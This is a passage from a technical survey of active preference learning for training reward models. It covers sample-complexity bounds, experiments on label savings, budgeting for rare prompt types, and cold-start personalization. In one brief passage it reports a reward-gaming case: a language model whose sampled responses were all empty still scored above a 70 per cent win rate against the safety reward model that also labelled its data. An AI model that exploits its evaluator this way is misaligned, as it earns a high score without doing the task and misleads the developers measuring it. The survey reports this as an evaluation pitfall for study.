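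Zhao and Jun also derive a method from experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies how to divide a budget of observations. Research on preference data commonly uses two standard designs. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest margin of error for any pair. Neither accounts for how far a pair's reward difference is from zero.

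Their design does. Let λ give each pair's share of the labels, and let H(λ) be the information those labels provide per label. After t labels, the margin of error for a pair is roughly √(zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / t), times a logarithmic factor. The sign is settled once the margin falls below the reward difference |z·θ|. Squaring both sides and solving for t gives

t > zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (z·θ)².

The pair with the largest value on the right determines how many labels the learner needs, so the design minimizes that value over λ. The minimum, ρ*, is the main instance-dependent term in Zhao and Jun's bound, which they describe as the first of its kind for active preference learning.

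The best shares depend on the unknown weights, so the method approaches them in stages:

1. Collect warm-up labels with a G-optimal design and fit a first estimate.
2. Calculate the best shares for the unsettled pairs from the latest estimate, and collect those labels.
3. Drop the pairs whose estimated reward difference exceeds a threshold, halve the threshold and return to step 2 until no pairs remain.
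4. Collect a fresh label for every query made in step 2, and fit the final reward model to the new labels alone.

The last step doubles the number of labels the main stage needs. Zhao and Jun need it because their formula for the margin of error assumes that the learner chose the pairs without seeing the labels it fits. The greedy rule skips this step and is much easier to compute, but it has no comparable general guarantee.

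### What a near-tie costs

Zhao and Jun compare the greedy rule with Das and colleagues' rule on a simple example with d pairs. Each pair depends on a separate feature, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. All the pairs have a reward difference of 1 except one near-tie, which has a difference of ε. The number of labels each pair needs is inversely proportional to the square of its reward difference.

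Das and colleagues' rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair receives about as many as the near-tie needs, for a total of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops labelling each easy pair once the preference is clear, which reduces the total to order d + 1/ε². With d = 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun's lower bound shows how large those constants must be. Before a learner can be confident about a pair, its labels have to rule out every reward function that reverses the preference. The evidence from each label is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label probabilities under the true reward function and under the alternative. For a pair with its own feature, the alternative that is hardest to exclude is one just past an exact tie. If the divergence from a tie is D, the pair needs at least

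ln(1/(2.4δ)) / D

labels on average. For δ = 0.05, this is about 19 labels for a reward difference of 1 and about 1,700 for a difference of 0.1. The 100 pairs therefore need at least 3,600 labels in total, or 170,000 if the learner labels them all equally often. Both numbers are 17 or 18 times as large as the formulas suggest, but the ratio between them, about 47, is close to the 50 that the formulas predict.

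For pairs that share features, Zhao and Jun prove that ρ* is at most κ/8 times the corresponding term in the lower bound, where κ now depends on the largest true reward difference. This factor is about 2.8 for a difference of 3, 19 for a difference of 5 and 2,750 for a difference of 10. The main term of their bound is therefore close to optimal when reward differences are moderate, but could be far from optimal when they are extreme. The full bound also includes logarithms and the labels used in the warm-up.

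This lower bound plays the same role as the certificates for acceptance rules. It applies to each reward function separately, so a prior cannot reduce it if the learner must guarantee the same accuracy for every reward function. The prior affects only how often hard cases occur. For example, if the smallest reward difference ε is uniformly distributed between m and 1, the number of labels is of order 1/m² in the worst case, but the average of 1/ε² is only 1/m.

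| Smallest possible difference, m | Worst case, 1/m² | Average, 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

Both columns grow without limit as m approaches zero. A learner that must get every sign right therefore has an infinite expected label count under a flat prior from 0 to 1, even though each problem takes a finite number of labels.

The difficulty is smaller for Das and colleagues' goal, because a mistake on a near-tie of size ε lowers the reward by only ε. A developer who accepts a regret of 0.1 doesn't need to settle the near-tie in the example. Zhao and Jun point out that reinforcement learning uses every response's score. That is a good reason to want accurate scores, but a much weaker reason for using hundreds of labels to find the sign of a tiny difference, because getting the sign right barely changes the scores. They leave open how the reward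 model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

Developers can also avoid some near-ties when they build the pool. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies pairs built from the best of several sampled responses. It uses a result by Pukdee and colleagues that the number of comparisons needed depends on the reward difference between responses and on how well the comparisons connect them. When the differences are larger, more error in the estimated rewards is tolerable, and better connections reduce that error.

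### From the formula to a labelling budget

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs with ten features and wants every sign right with 95 per cent confidence. Zhao and Jun's formula for the warm-up alone is

N₀ = 3 × (1 + ω) × (1/κ₀) × d × γ × ln(2n(2 + n)/δ),
γ = 64 × (d × ln 6 + ln((2 + k)/δ)).

Here n is the number of pairs in the pool, k is the number of different pairs in the warm-up, ω is an allowance for rounding, and κ₀ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the true reward differences. Even with the most favourable values, ω = 0 and 1/κ₀ = 4, the formula gives 3.74 million labels if the warm-up uses all 1,000 pairs. It still gives 3.36 million if the warm-up uses only 55 pairs, the number a G-optimal design needs with ten features. For comparison, Wu and Sun estimate that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, used about 30,000 items of human feedback.

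The developer might need far fewer labels without active learning. If every reward difference is at least 1, annotators prefer the better response at least 73 per cent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, then implies that the majority of 93 independent labels per pair gives the right sign for all 1,000 pairs with 95 per cent probability. This method takes 93,000 labels and doesn't use the features.

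The formula therefore can't be used to budget for labels, and a developer would have to run a pilot to estimate how many are needed. It does describe how the requirement scales. Doubling the pool to 2,000 pairs raises N₀ by only 11 per cent, because labels on some pairs also inform the learner about others. Doubling the number of features to 20 multiplies N₀ by 3.3. Zhao and Jun tested the design on artificial data, using a practical version with five warm-up labels per feature.

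### Tests of the greedy rule and the design

That test had 100 pairs and 15 features, so the warm-up took 75 labels. Sixty pairs were easy, with reward differences of 0.61 to 1.00, and 40 were near-ties, with differences of about 0.045 to 0.09. Zhao and Jun counted a pair as settled if its estimated difference exceeded its estimated margin of error. After 10,048 labels, and again after 20,000, the design had settled more pairs than any of five other methods, including random selection, D-optimal design and Das and colleagues' rule. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. It spent most of its labels on the near-ties, which had similar features, and learned too little about the other features to settle many of the easy pairs.

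The greedy rule was tested on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. A small language model, Gemma 2, supplied the features and stayed fixed, so the learner fitted only the weights on those features. The learner selected 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted preferences on new pairs more accurately than all five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, probably because it makes little use of the labels it collects. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. This pattern fits the formula for the greedy rule, which combines a margin of error with an estimated difference.

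In another test, the trained reward models each picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. On average, the greedy rule did better than every alternative at all three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. The tests on dialogues used one recorded label per pair, so the learner could not request the repeated labels that the theory relies on to settle near-ties.

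### Dependence on the reward range

The factor κ grows exponentially with the largest reward difference, and so did earlier bounds for online RLHF, in which the language model keeps generating new responses for people to label. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this growth to comparisons with a poor response. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 8 and 10 and a poor one has a reward of 0. Annotators prefer the good responses to the poor one 99.97 and 99.995 per cent of the time, so it takes thousands of these comparisons to tell which good response is better. If annotators compare the two good responses directly, they pick the better one 88 per cent of the time, and a handful of labels is enough.

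Chen and colleagues therefore replace the opponent in stages. The language model trains against responses from a fixed opponent, then becomes the opponent for the next stage. Each stage improves a weak opponent by at least a constant amount of reward, so about R stages are enough for a reward range of R. The method needs on the order of d × R⁷/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. They present this as the first bound that grows polynomially with the range, which settles a question that Xie and colleagues had left open.

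A polynomial bound can be higher than an exponential one. R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 22. At R = 10, where annotators already agree almost every time, R⁷ is ten million and e^R is about 22,000. The practical gains in Chen and colleagues' main experiment were small. After three rounds of training with their method, a version of Llama 3 had a win rate of 73.3 per cent on new prompts, compared with 73.0 and 72.4 per cent with two existing methods.

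For some methods, however, the exponential dependence comes from the algorithm itself, so a better proof could not remove it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses to one prompt, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. An optimistic learner favours responses that might turn out to be good. If it misses the good response early on, it remains unsure how the two poor ones compare with it, so it keeps sampling both and comparing them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16 per cent, the learner stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable score for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

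Li and Yan address this problem by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, as Wu and Sun do. Li and Yan's regret bound is polynomial in every parameter, but the proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another line of work, which avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in terms of the chance that annotators prefer a response, instead of its reward. This measure can make large losses in reward look small if the response is compared with a weak one. In the example with rewards of 8 and 10, choosing the worse response loses 2 in reward but only 0.03 percentage points in the chance of being preferred to the poor one.

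Theorists have also studied learners that follow their current best estimate without deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that such a learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the score includes a penalty for departing from the original model. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a factor for the complexity of the reward functions from this bound but keeps a factor of e^(2η), where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. This factor is about 22,000 for η = 5 and about 485 million for η = 10.

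*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that total regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the learner runs, under conditions that exclude near-ties, where regret is positive but arbitrarily small. Few of the newer bounds adapt to the difficulty of a particular problem. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) gives a bound that grows with √T when regret ignores the regularization penalty. It describes this bound as reflecting worst-case hardness and lists instance-specific guarantees as future work.

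## Measured label savings in language-model training

The formulas in the previous section are too loose to set a labelling budget, so developers have to rely on experiments that compare active selection with random selection. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward models to the answers and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. To test this rule, they repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They report mixed results, with selection by disagreement making performance worse on some tasks.

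The timing of the queries had a clearer effect. Agents did poorly if all their labels came from the start of training, before they had developed the behaviour that needed judging. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

Several groups applied active selection to language models in 2024. Muldrew and colleagues picked the prompts on which the model was least certain how to respond, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in reward. Dwaracherla and colleagues, like Melo and colleagues, estimated a reward model's uncertainty with a set of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Dwaracherla's group found that this uncertainty worked well for choosing which pairs to label, but they improved only the reward model, not the language model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute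 and colleagues, 2026) puts the label savings reported in earlier work at a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts than its own.

### Experiments that found savings

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report the largest saving. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied the labels in place of human annotators. For each prompt, the learner sampled 16 responses and requested a label for the pair with the outcome its 100 small networks disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000.

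Active selection accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. The conventional pipeline collected all its labels on responses from the original model, whereas the new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. The new method also included a small change to the training rule that stopped performance from collapsing. The right baseline for active selection is a version with the same updates that picks two of the 16 responses at random, and this version also did much better than the conventional pipeline. Choosing the pairs actively improved results further, but Asghari and colleagues do not report how many labels this alone saved. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolating from curves fitted to at most 200,000.

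*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) makes a more direct comparison on a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. It uses prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and labels from PairRM, another reward model. Its method picks one response that is probably good, then a second that is either also strong or hard to compare with the first. A setting α controls the balance between these two kinds of second response.

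| Training labels | Runs | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 63.5% |

All five values of α beat random pairs at both budgets. However, the table shows whichever value did best on the test data, which probably overstates the gain. Random selection also did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

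The best selection rule depends on what the labels are for. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight methods of choosing comparisons for training reward models, using three language models with two to eight billion parameters and labels from a stronger reward model. The best and most stable results came from D-optimal design, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer. This method favours pairs that differ in many features and multiplies each pair's contribution by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The factor is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent, so the method avoids comparisons with an obvious winner.

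Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that response pairs with an obvious winner can be useful. They collected responses from 30 language models to about 60,000 prompts and had a large language model judge the pairs. They used the labels to train a reward model and to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO average covers four benchmarks, one of which tests instruction following.

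| How the pair is chosen | DPO average | Instruction following | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +2.8 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +1.9 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that may be best (DTS) | +2.3 | +3.4 | +22.4 |
| A likely winner and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +1.6 | +1.7 | +23.0 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | +12.7 | +5.0 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +2.5 | +33.9 |
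| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | +11.1 | −1.6 | +31.8 |
| Large model against small, no labels (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +4.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues' own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, produced better DPO models with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random pair selection did with 60,000. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set without active selection.

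A large gap helps because DPO uses each pair as an example to learn from. The label on an obvious comparison gives little information about the reward function, but the model can still learn from the pair what to do and what to avoid. DeltaQwen, the most extreme case, assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model always gives a better response than one with 0.6 billion, so it needs no queries. This prior gave the best DPO average, but the reward model trained on the same pairs improved far less than one trained on random pairs. DeltaQwen also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

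### Experiments that found no savings

Three of the active methods in Melikidze and colleagues' table (InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB) did worse than random selection after DPO. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses but paired them with other good responses, which left the language model little to learn from.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule modelled on that of Muldrew and colleagues with random selection under the same labelling budget. The study trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters by online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current model's responses. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. The annotator was one of several reward models or versions of GPT-5.

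Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the annotator preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and annotator, and active selection in the other ten. Some of the differences were large. One small model, with GPT-5-mini labelling for harmlessness, reached a win rate of 85 per cent with random pairs and 66 per cent with actively selected ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models need little steering and that their own responses already supply a varied set of comparisons.

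They also object to the computing time, since each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and nine without. This matters when a machine provides the labels. But if a graphics processor rents for $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 20 cents, far less than a batch of human labels. The lack of improvement is a stronger objection, though it applies to only one selection rule.

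Active selection also gave little or no gain in experiments outside language modelling. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 pairs of trajectories from a simulated maze. The learner then trained on 15 labels, chosen either at random or actively. With each person's labels used separately, random selection did slightly better than choosing by disagreement between reward models. With all 600 labels pooled, random selection scored 122.5 and disagreement scored 122.6, while three other active rules scored between 104 and 107. Active selection did better on the original dataset, which had far more pairs to choose from.

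On simulated control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) compared random selection with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. Active selection gave a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips were more useful per query but took people longer to judge.

### Why savings differ from theory

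**Redundant pools.** Active selection can save many labels only if most of the available pairs are useless. If a share u of the pairs is useful and all useful pairs are equally informative, a perfect selection rule needs u times as many labels as random selection. It saves 90 per cent of the labels if one pair in ten is useful, but only 10 per cent if nine in ten are. In Asghari and colleagues' example of a useless pair, the model was asked whether a comment was positive or negative and produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.". A preference between these would reveal almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.". A pool with many near-duplicates therefore favours active selection, but Oh and colleagues' pools may have contained few.

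The theory usually lets the learner revise its choice of queries after every label rather than after a whole batch. If the 500 most uncertain pairs in a batch all concern the same kind of request, the first few labels may make the rest redundant. D-optimal design reduces this problem by scoring the batch as a whole, but it still did better with smaller batches when Shen and colleagues varied the batch size from 125 to 1,000. The other methods showed no clear trend. Retraining their small reward network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so computing time need not rule out small batches.

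**Simulated annotators.** Labels from a reward model all follow one reward function, while labels from a group of people do not. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of simulated labels on most games, and often only as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. Human labels worked better on one robot task because the instructions asked people to favour an upright posture.

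Noise can also cancel a saving if active selection favours difficult comparisons. Suppose annotators are wrong on 10 per cent of random pairs and 25 per cent of chosen pairs. By the earlier formula, each answer provides 0.53 bits for a random pair and 0.19 bits for a chosen pair, so a chosen pair needs about 2.8 times as many answers for the same information. A selection rule that would halve the number of labels needed if annotators made no errors would then need about 40 per cent more labels than random selection. *ActiveDPO* (2025) likewise predicts that active methods will perform similarly on very noisy data.

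Evaluating a language model with the same simulated annotator that labelled its training data can also give misleading results. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a reward model designed for safety was used both to provide the labels and to calculate the win rate. By step 500, all 16 responses sampled from the language model were empty, yet its win rate was above 70 per cent.

The guarantees in the previous section assume that each pair has fixed features, but training changes those features, so a pair that looked informative earlier may no longer be. The uncertainty estimates are also incomplete. Cercola and colleagues trained about six million weights in the reward model but calculated uncertainty for only the last 512 or so. *ActiveDPO* reports that different language models need different data, so a set chosen for one model may be less useful for its successor.

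### Average accuracy and rare prompts

The main results of these language-model experiments are averages over prompts, and an average can hide poor reward-model accuracy on a small group of prompts. Suppose 2 per cent of prompts describe medical emergencies and the rest are ordinary. The reward model has learned that people prefer detailed answers, but in an emergency they prefer a short instruction to call an ambulance.

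| Prompts | Share | Accuracy before more labels | Accuracy after more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 70% | 76% |
| Emergencies | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 69.4% | 75.3% |

Average accuracy rises by almost six points, although the reward model still picks the worse response in most emergencies. The average would rise by five points even if accuracy on emergencies fell to zero. A random test set of 500 prompts would include only about ten emergencies, too few to measure accuracy on them.

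Active selection does not reliably correct this. An uncertainty rule can find emergencies if their features are unusual, as in Das and colleagues' example of one odd prompt among 10,000. But if all the networks in an ensemble have learned to favour detailed answers, they will agree on the wrong response, and the rule will not select these cases for labelling.

Using fewer labels can also reduce coverage of rare prompts. Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. choose which responses to compare, but not which prompts to use, and request one comparison per prompt. Cutting the budget from 60,000 labels to 10,000 therefore also cuts the number of prompts to a sixth, so a type of prompt that makes up one in 1,000 appears about 10 times instead of 60. Average performance may be just as good, but these experiments do not show whether performance on that type also holds up.

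Results for separate benchmarks can reveal some failures that an average hides. In Melikidze and colleagues' table, the MaxMin method raised the average by 11.1 points, while instruction following fell by 1.6 points. DeltaUCB improved the average by 7.4 points more than random selection, but was no better on instruction following. Each benchmark covers many kinds of prompt, so its score could still hide a failure on one of them.

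Active selection may make collapses in individual training runs less common, but it doesn't prevent them. Oh and colleagues trained each model three times per setting and tested its general abilities on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. For example, a Gemma model trained for harmlessness lost 9.6 points with random pairs and nothing with actively selected ones. The spread across the three random-selection runs was about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. But a Llama model trained on general instructions lost 9.4 points with actively selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

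### Dividing a labelling budget

A developer who cares about rare prompts has to reserve labels for them. Suppose the budget is 20,000 labels, and the developer knows of five important prompt types, each making up 0.5 per cent of the pool. The developer could divide the labels as follows.

| Purpose | Labels |
|---|---|
| Test set of random prompts | 1,000 |
| Test sets for the five rare types, 400 each | 2,000 |
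| Extra training labels for the rare types, 300 each | 1,500 |
| General training | 15,500 |

The test sets measure accuracy to within about three percentage points overall and five for each rare type. Finding 400 examples of one rare type by random sampling would take about 80,000 prompts, so the developer has to search for them or write them.

Using all 20,000 labels on random training pairs would give each rare type about 100. Under the division above, each gets about 378, including those that turn up in general training. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, and labels on ordinary prompts don't reduce error on the rare types, this division roughly halves the error on each rare type compared with random selection and raises the error on ordinary prompts by about 14 per cent.

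The developer may not know all the important types in advance. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of any type that makes up 0.3 per cent of the pool. One wrong answer does not establish a pattern, but someone who reads the errors may recognise a type worth testing, so it makes sense to keep a few thousand of the general training labels in reserve until the errors have been read.

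The developer can test active selection on the first 2,000 general labels by choosing half the pairs actively and half at random, then training a reward model on each half. If the two models disagree on 20 per cent of the 1,000 test prompts, a difference in accuracy of less than about three points could be due to chance. The gain of 3.6 points that Cercola and colleagues found with 1,400 labels would be barely detectable. If the pilot shows no clear gain, the developer can select the remaining pairs at random, which is simpler and keeps the training data representative. The test set has to be random in either case, because accuracy on actively chosen pairs does not show how well the model does on ordinary ones.

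### When to stop labelling

For ordinary prompts, the developer can stop collecting labels when further batches no longer improve results on the random test set enough to be worthwhile. Under the square-root rule, going from 10,000 to 15,500 general training labels removes only about a fifth of the remaining error. Christiano and colleagues had already reached diminishing returns in 2017, when they estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 and the computing for a training run about $25.

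Rare types need a separate stopping rule, such as a minimum accuracy set in advance. To be reasonably confident that accuracy on one type is above 70 per cent, the developer needs to see about 75 per cent accuracy on that type's 400 test labels. Checking after every batch makes a type more likely to pass by chance, so the developer should check only a few times or keep some of the test labels for a final check.

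Annotator error limits the accuracy a reward model can reach on these tests. If 10 per cent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect model will agree with only 90 per cent of them. When accuracy levels off below the minimum, the developer can have several people relabel part of the test set. If they agree with one another much more often than the model agrees with them, more training labels or better features may help. If the model agrees with them at least as often as they agree with one another, the developer needs to find out why they disagree before buying more labels.

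## A new user and a prior learned from earlier users

The labels in the last two sections train one reward model for everybody. An assistant that adapts to individuals has far fewer answers to learn from, because a new user may be willing to answer only five or ten questions. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. The assistant's estimate of the user's preferences then comes mostly from its prior, which developers can build from earlier users' answers or from a language model's general knowledge.

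### Shared reward functions and personal weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, treat each user's reward function as a weighted sum of a few shared ones. One shared function might score how detailed a response is, and another how formal. Only the weights differ between users. The method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons in which many users judge the same pairs of responses, and record who gave each answer.
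2. Arrange the answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and split it into user weights and shared scores. Train a network to calculate the shared scores from the text, so that they also cover new responses.
3. For a new user, keep the network fixed and fit only the weights. Ask about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, much as Das and colleagues' rule does, and refit after each answer.
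4. Steer the language model's responses towards a high weighted sum, without retraining it.

With 40 answers per user, adding more than six shared functions brought little improvement, so the assistant has only a few weights to learn for each new user. *LoRe* (2025) also fixes the shared functions and fits a short list of weights for each new user.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on users simulated by a language model, each with two traits, such as liking short or formal answers. The table compares it with two earlier methods. Variational preference learning summarises a user's answers in a hidden code, while pluralistic alignment places users and responses as points in a space and favours responses near the user. The paper describes the scores as win rates in one place and as accuracy in predicting preferences in another.

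| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Pluralistic alignment | 56% | 59% | 61% |

In a separate test, 15 chosen comparisons were as useful as more than 40 random ones. There were 84 possible combinations of traits, so at most seven ideal yes-or-no questions would be needed to identify a user's combination. All combinations were meant to be equally common, so this test cannot show what happens to a user with unusual tastes.

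The only test with real people had 28 volunteers, who each judged 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 answers set the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 pairs each compared a personalised response with GPT-4o's standard one. The personalised response won 67 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The shared functions came from the simulated users, so better data might raise this rate. With 15 test pairs per volunteer, each person's win rate is uncertain by about 24 points, so the results don't show whether the method failed for a few of them.

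Earlier users' answers mainly restrict which preferences the method can learn here. The fitting procedure pulls all the weights towards zero and does not favour common combinations over rare ones, so a user with a rare combination needs about as many questions as anyone else. A user who cares about something that none of the shared functions measures is like a voter whose ranking is not single-peaked, and no number of comparisons will reveal what they want.

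### Learning which preferences go together

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, also learn which preferences tend to occur together. Their method, CAPE, starts from earlier users' complete profiles, which record how much each person wants features such as humour or formal definitions. In its simplest form, it fits a linear regression to these profiles. An answer about one feature then changes the predictions for all the others. For example, CAPE next asks about formal definitions if a user rejects a conversational tone, or about humour if the user likes it.

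The tests used simulated users who each cared about two to four features. There were 15 features to ask about and a limit of five questions. The table's scores are scaled so that a response written without any information about the user gets 0 per cent and one written from the user's full profile gets 100 per cent. The reinforcement-learning baseline is an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to ask questions that lead to well-matched responses.

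| Problems | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73% | 71% | 77% |
| Mathematical | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Social | 82% | 71% | 87% |
| Commonsense | 72% | 55% | 78% |

Most of the benefit comes before the first question. Assuming that everyone has average preferences achieves 72 to 82 per cent, and asking five questions adds four to six percentage points. Choosing the questions adaptively saves about one question compared with choosing them at random.

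The reinforcement-learning baseline shows that a method can do well on average and still ask useless questions. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. Bose and colleagues attribute this to training on a single score at the end of each conversation, which does not show which questions helped.

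### Questions written by a language model

A developer with no earlier users can have a language model write the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and told it to produce the most informative next question, though GPT-4 did not calculate how informative a question was. They compared examples for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions and open questions.

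The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and what a valid email address looks like. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others, as a baseline, wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Its questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, though the difference on the moral topic was not statistically significant. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

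Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, add an explicit calculation of information gain. To learn someone's taste in films, the method repeats these steps:

1. The language model writes at least five varied descriptions of what the user might like. The method discards any that conflict with earlier answers and gives the rest equal probability.
2. The model proposes eight multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last of five options.
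3. For each question, the model estimates how a person matching each description would answer. The method calculates the information gain from these estimates.
4. The user answers the question with the highest gain.

As with the robot's queries, a question scores badly if its answer is hard to predict but uninformative. An example is asking a film fan about ice cream.

In the game Twenty Questions, GPT-4o guessed the animal 45 per cent of the time when it made up its own questions and 93 per cent of the time with the full method. In a test on film preferences, 200 simulated users each answered five questions. Another model had written their profiles from real film ratings. The method's recommendations were rated higher than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Real users may be harder to question. Bose and colleagues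 cite an evaluation of leading language models in which 29 per cent of attempts to ask about preferences led to a worse match than a generic response.

### Who pays when the questions run out

As in Huffman's tree, a user type with probability p takes about log2(1/p) questions to identify. A type that makes up half the population takes about one question, while a type that makes up 1% takes about 6.6. Users of rare types therefore have to answer more questions or, if the number of questions is limited, have their preferences learned less accurately.

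Suppose half of an assistant's users are type A, 20 per cent are type B and 10 per cent are type C. The other 20 per cent are split evenly among 20 rare types. The assistant may ask any yes-or-no question, and everyone answers truthfully. It asks "is it A?", "is it B?" and "is it C?" in turn, then halves the list of rare types. If it has to stop after four questions, a user with a rare type has answered "no" to the first three, and the fourth answer has narrowed the list from 20 types to 10. The assistant guesses one of the 10 at random and is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

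| Plan | Most questions | Average questions | Error, types A to C | Error, rare types | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common types first, stop after four | 4 | 2.0 | 0% | 90% | 18% |
| Four questions for everyone | 4 | 4.0 | 0% | 35% | 7% |
| Common types first, no limit | 8 | 2.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average error of 18 per cent comes entirely from mistakes about one fifth of the users, so it understates the risk to them. The second plan uses all 16 possible sequences of four answers, so it can single out A, B and C and guess correctly for 13 of the 20 rare types. If the assistant chooses those 13 at random for each session, every rare-type user has a 35 per cent chance of a wrong result. No four-question plan is more accurate, but this one no longer saves the majority any questions. Without the four-question limit, asking about the common types first takes fewer questions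 in total and makes no errors, although rare-type users then answer seven or eight.

A question with five options can replace up to 2.3 yes-or-no questions, so five of them could in principle distinguish 3,125 types. This would require the options to divide the remaining types evenly each time, and the assistant would need to have those types on its list.

### How well learned priors fit unusual users

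Data from earlier users can easily miss rare types of user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which studies how reward models adapt to unseen users, uses one dataset with about 3,750 labelled pairs per person but only 40 people. A random sample of 40 has a 67 per cent chance of including nobody from a type that makes up 1 per cent of the population. The paper's other dataset, PRISM, contains conversations with language models from 1,287 people, about six each. About 13 of these people would belong to such a type, but each provides little information. Even PRISM has too little overlap between users and prompts for reward factorisation, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to fill in the missing judgements. Bose and colleagues' tests left out any feature that fewer than three users cared about, so they do not cover the rarest preferences.

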